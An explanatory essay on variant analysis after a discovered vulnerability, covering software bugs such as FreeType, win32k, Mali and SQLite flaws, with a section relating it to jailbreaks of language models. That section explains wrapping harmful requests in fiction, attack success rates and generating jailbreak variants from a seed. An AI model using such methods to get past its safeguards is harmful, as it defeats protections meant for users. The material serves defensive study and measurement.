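# Variant analysis after a discovered vulnerability, in software security and in jailbreak research

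## Why one discovered flaw prompts a search for others

In software security, variant analysis means taking a known flaw and searching for others with the same cause. *About CodeQL*, GitHub's documentation for a tool that searches code, calls the known flaw the seed. The mistake that made the seed possible is its root cause, and another working flaw that comes from the same mistake is a variant. People who test the safeguards of AI language models similarly start from one input that got past the safeguards, produce many inputs like it, and see which of those also work.

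### Software flaws and how people find them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to do damage. The CVE Program, an international catalogue of vulnerabilities, defines this damage in its *Terminology* as harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that the attacker reads data, alters it, or stops the system from working. Each entry in the catalogue has an identifier, such as CVE-2020-15999, so that people can tell they are discussing the same flaw. An exploit is the code or data an attacker uses to do this damage, and a patch is the vendor's repair. Google's threat analysts define a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploited against real targets before a patch was publicly available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days for 2025.

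No general procedure can prove that an arbitrary program is free of bugs. The 2023 lecture slides for CS155, a Stanford computer security course, make this point and treat each vulnerability as a counter-example to a claim of security. Engineers therefore look for counter-examples by reading code themselves and by using tools. Static analysis tools check code for suspicious patterns without running it. Fuzzers feed a program enormous numbers of odd or malformed inputs and record which ones make it crash. One fuzzer that Google runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine found 37 vulnerabilities in six months, according to *Fuzzers vs. AI* by Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software.

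All of these methods can work without a known flaw, but having one gives them a place to start. *Variant analysis with QL*, a 2019 PLDI conference talk, argues in its abstract for starting from a known flaw because many newly discovered flaws resemble known ones.

### One missing check in three functions

Imagine a program that opens photo albums. An album file holds a title, an author's name and a caption, and in front of each piece of text stands a number giving its length. The function that reads the title works like this:

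```
read_title(file):
    n = next number in the file       (the length field)
    copy n bytes from the file into title_box   (room for 64 bytes)
```

Whoever writes the file chooses n, which is 20 or 30 in an ordinary album. If a fuzzer produces a file in which n is 5,000, the copy runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites adjacent memory, which is called a buffer overflow, and the program crashes. Worse, an attacker who chooses the overflowing bytes carefully may be able to take control of the program.

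The developer who receives the report adds a line to `read_title` that rejects any n above 64. The reported file now does no harm, and the developer closes the ticket. But `read_author` and `read_caption` contain the same copy operation without the check. The flaw in each is a sibling of the reported bug, meaning a variant that is a separate flaw in other code. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program can see what the developer fixed, and so what to look for elsewhere.

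An engineer doing variant analysis would instead have started by finding the root cause, which is that the code uses a length taken from the file without comparing it with the size of the destination. The large value of 5,000 and the crash in the title function only describe the input that exposed the mistake. The next step is to state the root cause as a pattern that a person or a tool can search for: a number from the file reaches a copy operation as its length, with no size check in between. A pattern that mentions titles is too narrow and will only find `read_title` again, while one that covers every copy operation in the program is too broad and will return thousands of harmless lines.

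The search should then cover the whole program. Trail of Bits, a security firm, warns in *variant analysis*, its set of instructions for AI coding agents, that the other instances are rarely in the module where the first one was found. Suppose the search of the unpatched album program returns five places. One is `read_title` itself, a useful sign that the pattern describes the seed. The engineer then has to check the other four by building a test file for each. Two turn out to be harmless because an earlier function has already limited n, and the other two are the author and caption bugs.

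The engineer fixes all three functions in one patch, perhaps by moving the copy and its check into a shared function so that nobody can forget the check. The engineer also keeps the search and runs it on later versions of the program, because a colleague who adds `read_location` next year may well make the same mistake.

Even the fix to the reported function can be incomplete. If the program allows n to be negative, a check that rejects values above 64 will accept −1, and a copy routine that treats every length as positive will read −1 as a very large number. Such a patch blocks the reported input but leaves the root cause in place. Stone (2022), a Project Zero researcher reviewing that year's zero-days, described a case in Apple's iOS where a patch checked that a size was below a maximum but set no minimum.

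Maddie Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, described an incomplete fix in FreeType, a library that many programs use to draw fonts. In 2014 a Project Zero colleague reported that the function that loads images embedded in fonts could miscalculate an image's size and set aside too little memory for it. The maintainers added a check that rejected images more than 32,767 pixels wide or high. But the check ran after the code had stored the width and height in variables too small for large values, so a width of 65,537 became 1. Such an image passed the check, was given very little memory, and overflowed it when the code read in the picture at full size. Attackers were exploiting this in 2020. The second patch moved the check a few lines up so that it tested the original numbers. Stone judged that the same check in 2014 would have prevented both flaws.

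### Microsoft's workflow and Project Zero's four analyses

The Microsoft team that handles reports of vulnerabilities in the company's products described variant analysis in an August 2018 post. The team does it after root cause analysis, and explained that all the variants should be patched at once because attackers may exploit any that remain. As in the album example, the team writes a search for code that behaves like the original flaw, sorts the results, sends the real flaws to engineers to fix, and stores the search centrally for itself and other security teams to re-run.

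Two cases in the post show how much the results of a search can vary. One began with a faulty overflow check in Chakra, the JavaScript engine of Microsoft's Edge browser. A search for the same pattern found no other instances in Chakra but several in other parts of Windows. The other case began with a flaw in Edge itself. The search found four variants besides the reported bug, and the team rated all of them critical.

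Project Zero came to variant analysis by studying attacks that had already happened. In 2020 Stone published the template that the team fills in after each zero-day it studies, which already included an entry for places to look for variants. Two years later Stone recommended four kinds of analysis to vendors and independent researchers. In root cause analysis, the researcher works out the underlying vulnerability and how it may have got into the code. In variant analysis, they look for similar vulnerabilities by searching for the same pattern elsewhere, auditing the affected component more thoroughly, or changing a fuzzer that should have caught the bug. In patch analysis, they compare the proposed fix with the root cause, which would have caught the negative length in the album program. Exploit technique analysis covers what the attacker did once the flaw gave them a foothold. A defence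 against that technique can hamper attacks that use quite different bugs, though Stone noted that vendors build such defences less routinely than they patch.

Searching for variants makes it harder for attackers to replace a zero-day exploit that defenders have detected. Stone wanted attackers to have to start from scratch after each detection, which means finding a new vulnerability, learning an unfamiliar part of the software, and developing a new method of exploitation. If a variant of the old bug is still there, they can skip most of that work. Between December 2018 and January 2020, attackers exploited four closely related flaws in Internet Explorer's script engine, using the same method each time, and Google's threat analysts attributed all four exploits to one group. MIT Technology Review's *Google says it’s too easy for hackers to find new security flaws* (2021) reported that some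 of Microsoft's updates in that period left the attackers with only a line or two of code to change. The problem extended beyond Internet Explorer. By Stone's count, at least nine of the 18 zero-days detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched.

A minimal patch can still be a reasonable choice. Stone acknowledged that complete repairs take investment and planning, and that protecting users quickly can conflict with protecting them comprehensively. A vendor who holds back the fix for `read_title` while engineers search for similar bugs leaves users exposed to a known one. Still, a hurried fix may not protect users for long. In 2026 Project Zero described a Windows flaw that existed because Microsoft had fixed an earlier one incompletely. Fifteen people, including the researcher who wrote the post, had reported this second flaw. If that many well-meaning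 people noticed it, some attackers probably could have too.

### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they get past

A large language model is an AI system that learns from a vast body of text to write replies to users. Developers teach it to refuse harmful requests through safety training, a further round of training on selected examples and feedback. Many also add safety classifiers, which are separate models that inspect requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. These safeguards help, but according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers still got past them around half the time when they had ten attempts.

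A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards were meant to prevent. *SoK* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines it in terms of a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T, such as wrapping the request in a fictional story, and sends T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if a human or automated judge decides that the reply, M(T(P)), fulfils P. The judge compares the reply with P because T(P) may look nothing like what the attacker wanted.

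Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the prohibited output. In practice, many papers count requests instead, and a request counts as a success if any one of several tries works. The reported rate then depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that when p is 1%, 90 tries give a chance of about 60%, although the attack itself is no better.

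An attack's measured success rate depends at least as much on the judge, which decides whether a reply counts as a success, as on the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models. Attacks that translate the request into a little-used language succeeded 96.0% of the time under a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time under a language model that scored whether the reply was specific and convincing. When the researchers read 50 of the replies, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. An attack success rate is close to meaningless if it is reported without the judge and the number of tries, and any count of working jailbreaks has the same problem.

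A newly observed jailbreak, like the file that crashed the album program, is one input that exposed a weakness. Blocking its exact wording can leave a model just as vulnerable to an attacker who keeps the fictional story and changes the characters. Defenders therefore use the observed jailbreak as a seed to generate similar ones, and train or test a defence against the whole group. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the steady arrival of new attacks as the reason to build detectors that also work on unseen attacks. The comparison with software is weakest on root causes. In the album program, an engineer can fix three bugs by adding one missing check. A language model has no equivalent line of code to fix, and whether two jailbreaks work for the same underlying reason is often a matter of interpretation.

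A large number of working variants is hard to interpret on its own. If a tester turns one jailbreak into 50 that work, the safeguards may have been poor, but 50 successes out of 60 candidates are very different from 50 out of 60,000, and the 50 may be a single attack in 50 wordings. The variant yield is more useful because it combines the number of working variants with the number of candidates tried or the effort spent. In both software and AI, testers still have to interpret what a high yield shows about the defences that were in place.

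## What counts as a variant of a software bug

Under one rule for counting variants, a flaw counts as a variant of a seed if an attacker can exploit it, if exploiting it takes more than resending the reported input, and if a stated description of the seed's root cause also applies to it. This rule is more exact than Stone's advice to look for similar vulnerabilities, which doesn't specify how they must be similar. The rule has to include the description because every bug has several correct root-cause descriptions, and a flaw can be a variant under one of them and unrelated under another.

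The rule covers four situations: the same mistake occurs elsewhere in the same product, the patch leaves open another path to the original flaw, a later code change undoes a good patch, or a different project contains the same mistake. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) defines a patch as correct if it ends all exploitation of the vulnerability, and comprehensive if it covers every place that needs it. A patch that leaves the same mistake elsewhere in the product is therefore not comprehensive, and one that leaves a path open is not correct. The other two situations don't show a fault in the vendor's patch, because a regression can follow a patch that was both correct and comprehensive, and a vendor's patch doesn't repair another vendor's code.

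### The same flaw by another path

Win32k is the part of the Windows kernel that manages windows on the screen. It keeps a record for each window, and one field in the record gives the location of extra data. This field holds a memory address inside the program that owns the window if the window is an ordinary one, but an offset into the kernel's own memory if it is a console window, the kind that shows a command line. A flag in the record indicates which one the field holds.

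While creating a window, the kernel calls back into the program to allocate the window's extra data. During this callback, a malicious program could turn the window into a console window and return a number of its choosing. The kernel did not check whether the window's type had changed, so it used the number as an offset into its own memory, which let the attacker read and write there. *Inside Win32k Exploitation*, by the security firm Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, traces two flaws to this trick. Attackers exploited the earlier one, CVE-2021-1732, in 2021. According to Unit 42, Microsoft responded by making the window-creation function check that the window's type flag had not changed during the callback.

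Besides window creation, the kernel's code for menus, tooltips and task switching can also trigger the callback, but the new check did not cover those routes. They led to the later flaw, CVE-2022-21882, which a researcher known as RyeLv found for a hacking contest in October 2021. In *CVE-2022-21882*, RyeLv distinguishes the two flaws by the path that leads to the callback. Microsoft's second patch put the check at the end of the callback function, where it applies to every caller.

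One could also say that several functions each lacked a check on the window, which would make the two flaws siblings. A practical test is whether the existing code has a single place where one repair would remove both. Win32k had such a place, and Microsoft eventually put the check there.

An incomplete fix can also fail in the same function that the attacker used. In December 2021 Apple patched a flaw in the code that corrects uneven brightness and colour across an iPhone's display. Beer (2022), a Project Zero researcher who reconstructed the attack from a fake phone-company app, found that the code copied correction data into a buffer using a size that the app supplied. Its structure suggested that the size should never exceed 64, but nothing enforced this. The exploit supplied 70, so the copy ran 52 bytes past the end of the allocated memory. This is the iOS case in which, by Stone's account,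 the patch set a maximum but no minimum. Attackers exploited the remaining flaw (CVE-2022-22587), which Apple fixed in iOS 15.3.

A Windows printing flaw from 2020 shows how a patch can change the attack without fixing the cause. A program could send the printing process a message containing raw memory addresses, and so control what the process copied and where. Microsoft changed the messages to carry offsets instead of addresses, but Stone found while analysing the patch that an attacker could still choose bad offsets. The next patch checked that every copy stayed inside the message.

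Some patches do not stop the original attack. Stone noted that the test program for one Internet Explorer flaw still worked after Microsoft patched the flaw in 2019. A flaw like this is an unfixed bug and should not count as a variant.

### The same mistake in other code

The Pixel phone flaw in Stone's table for early 2022, CVE-2021-39793, is closely related to an earlier bug in the same driver, which Arm writes for its Mali graphics processors. An app can share part of its memory with the graphics processor through this driver. The driver requests the memory pages from the kernel and specifies whether they will be written to. The kernel needs this information because some pages are read-only, including those that hold code libraries shared between apps.

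The driver has one permission flag that lets the graphics processor write to memory and another that lets the main processor write to it. The driver should request write access if either flag is set, but the vulnerable function checked only the graphics flag. An attacker could therefore set only the main-processor flag and pass the driver a read-only page from a shared library. The driver would request read access to the page, then give the attacker's app a writable view of it.

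In *CVE-2021-39793*, Horn traced the flaw to duplicated code. One function in the driver requests pages immediately, and another requests them later. Arm had fixed the flaw in the first function about ten months earlier, as CVE-2021-28664, but missed it in the second. Horn thought an attacker could have found the second flaw by reading the earlier fix and looking for other places where the driver calls the same kernel function.

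Even here, the shared cause needs careful wording. Horn writes that both functions ignore the main-processor flag, but the code changes he quotes show that the earlier function tested that flag and missed the graphics flag. Describing the cause as ignoring the main-processor flag would therefore exclude the seed bug, so a description that covers both bugs is "tests one write flag where it should test both".

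Stone's June 2022 table described the Pixel flaw as the same bug as one in a different Linux subsystem and did not mention the earlier Mali bug. Horn points to a similar issue in etnaviv, a graphics driver in the main Linux source code, whereas Arm maintains its Mali driver separately. Vetter (2021) explained in the patch *drm/etnaviv* that a program could open any file as read-only memory, pass that memory to the driver, and then write to it with the graphics processor. Google's full-year table, published in 2023, pairs the Pixel flaw with CVE-2021-28664 instead. Both pairings are reasonable, but they support different criticisms. Arm should have checked its own duplicate function, but studying every fix in other people's graphics drivers is much more to expect of it.

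That expectation is somewhat stronger when two pieces of code have a common origin. Apple and Microsoft each took a copy of Adobe's font code more than 20 years ago and developed it separately. In November 2014 Microsoft received a report that one font instruction in its copy accepted a negative number of arguments, which let a malicious font read and write memory it should not reach. Apple's copy had the same mistake in another instruction, and attackers exploited it in 2020. Reading Microsoft's fix would probably have helped the attackers find it. But Stone doubted that normal disclosure practice would have led Apple to pick up the fix, since neither company was taking updates from a common source.

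### A flaw that came back

WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, stores the state of visited pages as objects in memory. It counts how many parts of the program are using each object, and deletes the object when the count reaches zero. In 2013 Sergei Glazunov, who later joined Project Zero, reported a function that used one of these objects without adding itself to the count. If a script replaced the history entry while the function was running, WebKit would delete the old object even though the function was still using it. This kind of bug is called a use-after-free, and attackers can often use it to take control of the program.

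Stone (2022) found that the developers had repaired the flaw thoroughly. They changed every path to the faulty operation, including a function called `loadInSameDocument`, which moves to another position on the same page. They also added a test and stopped scripts from running during the operation that Glazunov had attacked. In December 2016, a developer reorganising the code changed `loadInSameDocument` back to using the object without counting it. The commit touched 95 files, and Stone thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to understand the security effect of each change. The flaw remained until January 2022, when Apple patched it as a zero-day.

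The 2013 test did not catch the flaw because it used only the path in the original report, where the ban on running scripts still worked. To trigger the flaw in 2022, Stone and Glazunov had to find another moment when a script could run. They used the event that fires when scrolling moves the focus away from a text box.

The flaw's return hardly counts against the original fix. Stone judged the 2013 patch correct and complete, and an unrelated change three years later brought the flaw back. The return is better evidence of how the project protected the fix afterwards. The developers had repaired more paths than they tested, but to test `loadInSameDocument` they would have had to invent an attack that nobody had yet demonstrated. Running a saved search on each new version for functions that use these objects without counting them might have been an easier safeguard, though someone would still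 have had to read the results.

### How abstractly to state the root cause

For the iPhone display flaw, what counts as a variant depends on how the original flaw is described. The narrowest description is that the display-correction code does not check that the size is at most 64. Taken literally, this covers only the 2021 flaw, because the 2022 flaw remained after Apple's patch added a maximum. The broader description "does not check that the size is within range" covers both.

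A slightly wider description is that code on the display chip uses a size from an app without checking it. Beer found 44 places in the chip's software that appeared to register handlers of the same general kind as the faulty one. With this description, an engineer can read all 44 handlers and look for a missing size check. Some may contain the same mistake, though many probably do not.

At the next level up, the flaw is that the software trusts input. Apple's summary of the 2022 flaw, reproduced in Rapid7's *OS X update for IOMobileFrameBuffer (CVE-2022-22587)* (2022), is this general. It says only that Apple fixed a memory corruption issue with "improved input validation". Many more flaws qualify as variants at this level, including the FreeType flaw, the negative argument counts in the font code and the bugs in the album program. Google Project Zero's *CVE-2022-22675* describes another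 in Apple's video-decoding software, which read a count of up to 255 from the video and copied that many elements into a buffer with room for 32. Neither of Google's tables for 2022 lists the video flaw as a variant of anything, although its missing check closely resembles the one in the display code.

CIRCL's *CVE-2022-22587 (GCVE-0-2022-22587)*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as an out-of-bounds write, meaning that the program writes outside the memory set aside for the data. The broadest description of the flaw is "memory error", which also covers the WebKit and win32k flaws, even though those did not involve an unchecked size.

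A bug description is too broad to guide a search when an engineer can't work out from it what to look for in the code. The useful pattern for the album program specified where a number came from, which operation used it, and what check should have come between them. "Trusts input" specifies none of these precisely, and nearly every program takes input. "Memory error" describes only the damage that follows from a mistake. Such bug classes are useful for statistics and for choosing defences that make a whole type of flaw harder to exploit, but they are poor starting points for finding variants.

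Bug class labels can even send the search in the wrong direction. Horn classes the Pixel flaw as broken access control, but the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists it as an out-of-bounds write (as shown in Vulners' *CVE-2021-39793*), and STAR Labs' *Mali-cious Intent* (2025) puts it in a similar memory-buffer category. The attacker wrote to a page that should have been read-only and didn't need to write past the end of a buffer, so an engineer looking for missing size checks would have missed the related flaw. A search by class could also separate the two win32k flaws, which share a cause, because Google Project Zero's *CVE-2021-1732* classes the earlier one as a flag out of sync and RyeLv classes the later one as type confusion.

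A search for variants often works best when it is somewhat broader than the first accurate description of the bug. Arm described three Mali bugs in the same words, as making read-only pages writable. Two of them are the pair in the duplicated code. The third, CVE-2021-44828, also comes from a missing check of the CPU write flag, but it does not involve the kernel function called in the other two, so a search for calls to that function would miss it.

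In the patch *drm/etnaviv*, Lusk (2026) describes a search for drivers that record whether a buffer is read-only but ignore that record when they give a device access to the buffer. This description can be applied to different drivers because it names no particular function or company, and it identifies two pieces of code to compare. The search led to etnaviv, a driver that Vetter had patched five years earlier, where the code gave the graphics processor write access to every buffer. Vetter had already observed that only one call in the driver checked the read-only setting. The search also found a similar bug in another Linux driver, but a fix for it already existed. Another developer had found the etnaviv bug independently. Lusk had no suitable hardware and had only compiled the proposed fix, so the etnaviv bug is a plausible variant found by reading code, without a demonstrated attack.

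### Shared routes and neighbouring bugs

Follina (CVE-2022-30190) is harder to classify. Stone's table pairs it with CVE-2021-40444, a flaw in MSHTML, the old Internet Explorer engine that Microsoft Office used to display web content. In both attacks, an Office document fetched a web page from the attacker's server. The 2021 page exploited MSHTML, while the 2022 page launched a Windows diagnostic tool and got it to run the attacker's commands. Even a complete fix for the MSHTML flaw would not have changed the diagnostic tool.

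Follina is a variant of the earlier bug only if their shared root cause is that Office documents can fetch web content and use it to reach other parts of Windows. Microsoft could act on that description by restricting what documents may fetch or launch. But it describes a route that attackers used, and Stone's exploit technique analysis would be a more natural way to find it. On a strict reading, Follina is a related attack and not a variant, and Stone's count of variants in early 2022 falls from nine to eight.

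Other bugs have little in common except their location. Stone (2020) wanted to find variants of CVE-2019-1458, a win32k flaw that attackers had exploited. Without a copy of the exploit, Stone compared patched and unpatched versions of the program to work out what Microsoft had fixed. In doing so, Stone accidentally found a different bug in the same task-switching code, according to Google Project Zero's *CVE-2019-1458*. Two bugs there within three months were a good reason to examine the code more closely, but they do not establish a common cause. Stone similarly conceded later that one could argue a flaw in Chrome's media code was not a variant of the zero-day that followed, but it had been an early sign that the component mishandled its objects' lifetimes.

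Horn's work on the Mali driver shows why this matters for counting. After hearing about the Pixel flaw in a preview of Stone's talk, Horn examined the driver and found five more exploitable vulnerabilities in three weeks. Beer (2022) reported that one led to kernel memory corruption, one revealed physical memory addresses to apps, and three let an attacker keep using pages after returning them to the system. These effects suggest that the bugs had causes other than the mishandled write flags. Horn's audit counts as variant analysis in Stone's sense, even if it found no variants in the strict sense. Counting the five as variants of the Pixel flaw would confuse how often Arm's programmers had made one particular mistake with how many bugs of any kind their driver contained.

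## How variants are searched for in code

### Reading the code around the seed

Horn's work on the Mali driver was a manual audit. In a manual audit, the researcher starts with the function that contained the seed, works out what its programmer got wrong, and then reads the functions that call it, the functions it calls, and any code that does a similar job. In the album program, the researcher would read `read_author` and `read_caption` straight after `read_title`. A text search can list every call to the same copy routine, but it can't show whether a size check comes before each one.

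A careful reader can notice mistakes that nobody has described yet, as Horn did. In its post on the AI agent Big Sleep, Google Project Zero observes that understanding one bug often leads a researcher to other problems in the same code, and calls manual variant analysis cost-effective for attackers. Attackers have the easier task because they need only one working variant, while defenders want to find them all.

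Manual audits become impractical as code grows. Beer's 44 handlers on the iPhone's display chip are few enough to read. MSRC, Microsoft's vulnerability response team, had more than 400 handlers to check when it reviewed the firmware of a device in the Azure cloud service, and judged that reading them all would be tedious and error-prone. The same criticism of searching by hand or by text appears in the 2019 PLDI talk on variant analysis. People also have to repeat a manual audit whenever the code changes.

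### Matching copied code by signature

Programmers often copy code between projects, along with any flaws in it. Clone detectors look for these copies. They take the vulnerable code as it stood before the patch, reduce it to a signature, and compare this with signatures of code in other programs. In the simplest kind, the signature is a hash, a short value computed from the text of a whole function, so identical text gives an identical value. One of the baselines in *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (2024) works like this, but first replaces function names and parameters with placeholders so that renaming them doesn't hide a copy. Another tool, ReDeBug, takes the lines that the patch deleted, plus the lines around them, and searches for code that still contains them.

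Patched copies cause false alarms because they can look almost identical to vulnerable ones. The fix to `read_title` adds one line, so a signature that covers only the copy operation would match the function both before and after the fix. The tool MVP therefore makes separate signatures for the flaw and the patch, and reports only code that matches the flaw's signature but not the patch's. It also ignores statements irrelevant to the flaw, so unrelated edits to the function are less likely to prevent a match.

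Signatures are most useful when many projects have copied the same code. *A Slicing-Based Approach for Detecting and Patching Vulnerable Code Clones* (2025) cites CVE-2006-3084, a flaw in how code handled privileges. 42 systems had reused that code, and researchers found the vulnerability in 28 of them, including 20 where nobody had reported it before. Each copy still has to be checked, because the researchers did not find the vulnerability in the other 14 systems.

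The method is much weaker once programmers have rewritten the copied code. *VulCoCo* (2025) criticizes early detectors for this and adds a step in which a language model judges whether a candidate still contains the flaw. Variants that did not arise from copying are even harder to find. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) describe a Linux flaw that developers repaired by adding the same kind of memory-clearing line to three functions with different parameters and surrounding code. After testing existing detectors, they conclude that developers need better ones. A simple signature could miss even duplicated code like that in the Mali driver, because the faulty lines in its two functions test different flags.

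### Turning the root cause into a query

Microsoft searched for variants with Semmle QL, which is now GitHub's CodeQL. The tool first compiles a program into a database that records every variable, function, addition and comparison, and how they relate. An engineer then writes a query that describes the root cause as a combination of these parts. The query can use facts that a text search can't detect, such as a variable's size in bits.

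The faulty overflow check in Chakra used a common test, `x + y < x`, for whether the sum of two unsigned numbers is too large. A sum that exceeds the largest number that fits wraps around to a small value, which makes the comparison true. In 16 bits, for example, 65,000 + 1,000 wraps around to 464. But C and C++ convert 16-bit numbers to a larger type, usually 32 bits wide, before adding them. The sum is then 66,000, which is not less than 65,000, so the check never detects an overflow.

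Microsoft turned this explanation into a query that looks for code comparing a variable with a sum that includes the same variable, where both numbers in the sum are narrower than 32 bits. The query excludes cases where the programmer explicitly converts the sum back to a small type before comparing, because the check then works. It doesn't mention Chakra or any of its functions, so the team could run it unchanged on the other Windows components where it found more instances.

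Finding variants of the critical flaw in Edge required a query about the order of events. A browser function obtained the address of a block of memory, called into the JavaScript engine to read another argument, and then used the address. During the call, a malicious page could run its own script and free the memory. The query looked for code that obtains such an address, then makes a call that may run a script, and then uses the address. Several engine functions can run a script, so the team identified the internal function that does this job and had the query include every function that could eventually call it. This condition was looser than a list of names, which would have covered only the functions that the engineer remembered. The query that included it found the four critical variants.

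In its later review of the Azure firmware, MSRC had no seed and was looking for types of bug it expected in C code, but it adjusted its queries as someone looking for variants would. Each of the firmware's roughly 400 handlers receives a message that an attacker might control. The team searched for paths along which data from the message (the source) reached an array index (the sink). Searching for every array index without a size check would have returned mostly harmless code, and requiring a path from the message removed much of it. The team also added a barrier, a rule that stops following a value once the program has tested it in some condition. This query found 18 vulnerabilities in 15 handlers. When the team replaced the array index with other sinks, such as the size given to a memory copy, it found another 17 in 13 handlers.

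By default, the tool follows a value only while it stays unchanged, so it loses track of a value if the program subtracts 2 from it. The team therefore switched to taint tracking, which also follows values that the program computes from the attacker's data. This looser search returned all the earlier results and three more vulnerabilities, in which a subtraction could make an array index negative.

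The team then looked for handlers that let an attacker choose which file to open. The first query required a file name to flow from the message to the operation that opens the file. It returned nothing, although the team knew the device well enough to expect results. A much looser query matched any handler that could reach a file-opening operation through a chain of function calls, leaving out operations with a fixed file name. It returned five results, two of which were real vulnerabilities. The strict query missed them because the attack takes two messages, one that stores the file name and another that makes the device read or write the file.

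### Missed variants and false alarms

These adjustments trade recall, the share of real variants that a search finds, against precision, the share of its results that are real variants. The strict file query had a recall of zero, and the looser one had a precision of 40%. MSRC gives no precision figure for its other queries, reporting the vulnerabilities they found but not the number of harmless results.

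A precision of 40% is acceptable when a query returns five results. If it returned 5,000 at the same precision, engineers would have to read 3,000 harmless ones and would probably start to overlook real flaws. How much a team can loosen a query therefore depends mainly on how many results it returns and how long each takes to check. A critical flaw in a browser also justifies more reading than a minor one in an internal tool.

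Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many real variants exist. A query that finds the seed may still miss its variants, since the engineer wrote the query based on the seed.

Shortcuts that reduce false alarms can also hide some kinds of variant. MSRC's barrier treated a value as safe if the program had used it in any earlier condition, and the team said it assumed such checks were correct. Under this rule, the album program looks safe after its incomplete fix, although −1 still gets past the check, and the iPhone display code would look safe after Apple's first patch. A team that wants to find incomplete fixes has to either make the barrier require a check at both ends of the range, or drop the barrier and read more harmless code.

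### Changing a fuzzer so that it finds the seed

Stone's advice on variant analysis includes changing the fuzzer that should have caught the bug. The engineer first finds out why it didn't. Perhaps the build that the fuzzer tests leaves out the vulnerable code, or the harness, the small program that passes inputs to the code, never calls the right function. The sample inputs may also lack a feature that the vulnerable code handles. Many fuzzers work by altering samples and keeping any altered input that makes the program execute new code. If none of the sample albums has a caption, the fuzzer may run for days, altering titles, without reaching `read_caption`.

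The engineer corrects the problem, here by adding an album with a caption, and runs the fuzzer on the unpatched program to confirm that it finds the seed vulnerability. The engineer then runs it on the patched program. Any new crash may be a variant or an unrelated bug in code that nobody had fuzzed properly.

A crash found by fuzzing comes with the input that caused it, which leaves much less doubt than a query result about whether the bug is real. Someone still has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it. Fuzzing also doesn't depend on a correct description of the root cause. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), which describes how the Chrome team now uses AI to find bugs, still rates fuzzing as especially effective for bugs that involve distant parts of the code or combine seemingly unrelated operations.

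However, a fuzzer can only report errors it can detect. It could easily miss the Pixel driver flaw, because the driver gives an app write access to a read-only page without crashing. Developers can make some silent errors detectable by adding assertions, statements that stop the program if a condition is false. They usually leave assertions out of released versions because the checks slow the program down.

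### Big Sleep and the SQLite bug

Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind built Big Sleep, an AI agent that uses a language model to read code, run programs and examine them in a debugger. The team said it started with variants because attackers kept exploiting variants of patched bugs, and fuzzing evidently wasn't catching them, and because a known bug gave the model a concrete theory to test, leaving it much less to guess than an open-ended search would.

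In 2024, the team ran its first large real-world trial on SQLite, a widely used database engine. It collected recent commits, or recorded code changes, and removed trivial ones by hand. For each remaining commit, it gave the agent the developers' message and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. It then asked the agent to search the current code for related problems that the developers might not have fixed.

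The successful run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its seed was a large commit that changed how SQLite handles certain search conditions in virtual tables, whose rows come from program code instead of stored data. The agent started with a vague theory that the code still handled some conditions wrongly. It adapted a test from the commit, but the test needed an extension missing from its copy of SQLite. The agent then looked for a virtual table that its copy did have, chose `generate_series`, which produces a list of numbers, and wrote a query that crashed the program. It correctly explained the cause only after the crash.

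SQLite describes each search condition in a record that includes a column number. Ordinary columns are numbered from 0, and −1 stands for the row's built-in identifier. The function that plans searches of `generate_series` subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result as an array index. For a condition on the row identifier, this gave −2, so the function wrote to memory before the start of the array. In the agent's test version, an assertion caught the bad index and stopped the program. In the release version, which has no assertion, the team found that the write corrupted a memory address that the function used moments later, and it judged the bug likely to be exploitable. The developers fixed it in early October 2024, on the day they received the report and before the faulty code had appeared in an official release.

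Existing fuzzing set-ups had missed the bug for mundane reasons. Google's public fuzzing service for open-source software, OSS-Fuzz, tested SQLite without the `generate_series` extension. Another harness contained an older version of the function that didn't have the bug. A third could test the same program the agent had tested, but few people seemed to use it.

The team then checked that the sample inputs contained the necessary keywords and ran AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer, for 150 CPU-hours without finding the bug. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary didn't solve the problem either, and the team concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started with an input very close to the one that caused the crash. Code coverage was a poor guide here, probably because harmless and harmful conditions execute many of the same lines with different numbers.

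This comparison provides little evidence about fuzzing in general. AFL is badly suited to database queries, since most of its random changes produce text that SQLite rejects as invalid. The team acknowledged this, called its results highly experimental, and thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. It didn't report how many commits the agent had examined or how many false reports it had made, so the trial's variant yield is unknown.

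The SQLite bug is also a doubtful variant. The team described it as only loosely related to the seed commit and reported no shared root cause. The commit seems mainly to have pointed to code worth examining, much as the Pixel flaw did for Horn.

### What agents have found since

Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw in 2025, CVE-2025-6965, this time starting from Google's threat intelligence. Walker (2025), a Google executive, writes in *A summer of security* that only attackers had known about the flaw and that Google found it before they could use it. Walker doesn't say what the intelligence contained, so it's unclear whether the agent had a known bug to work from.

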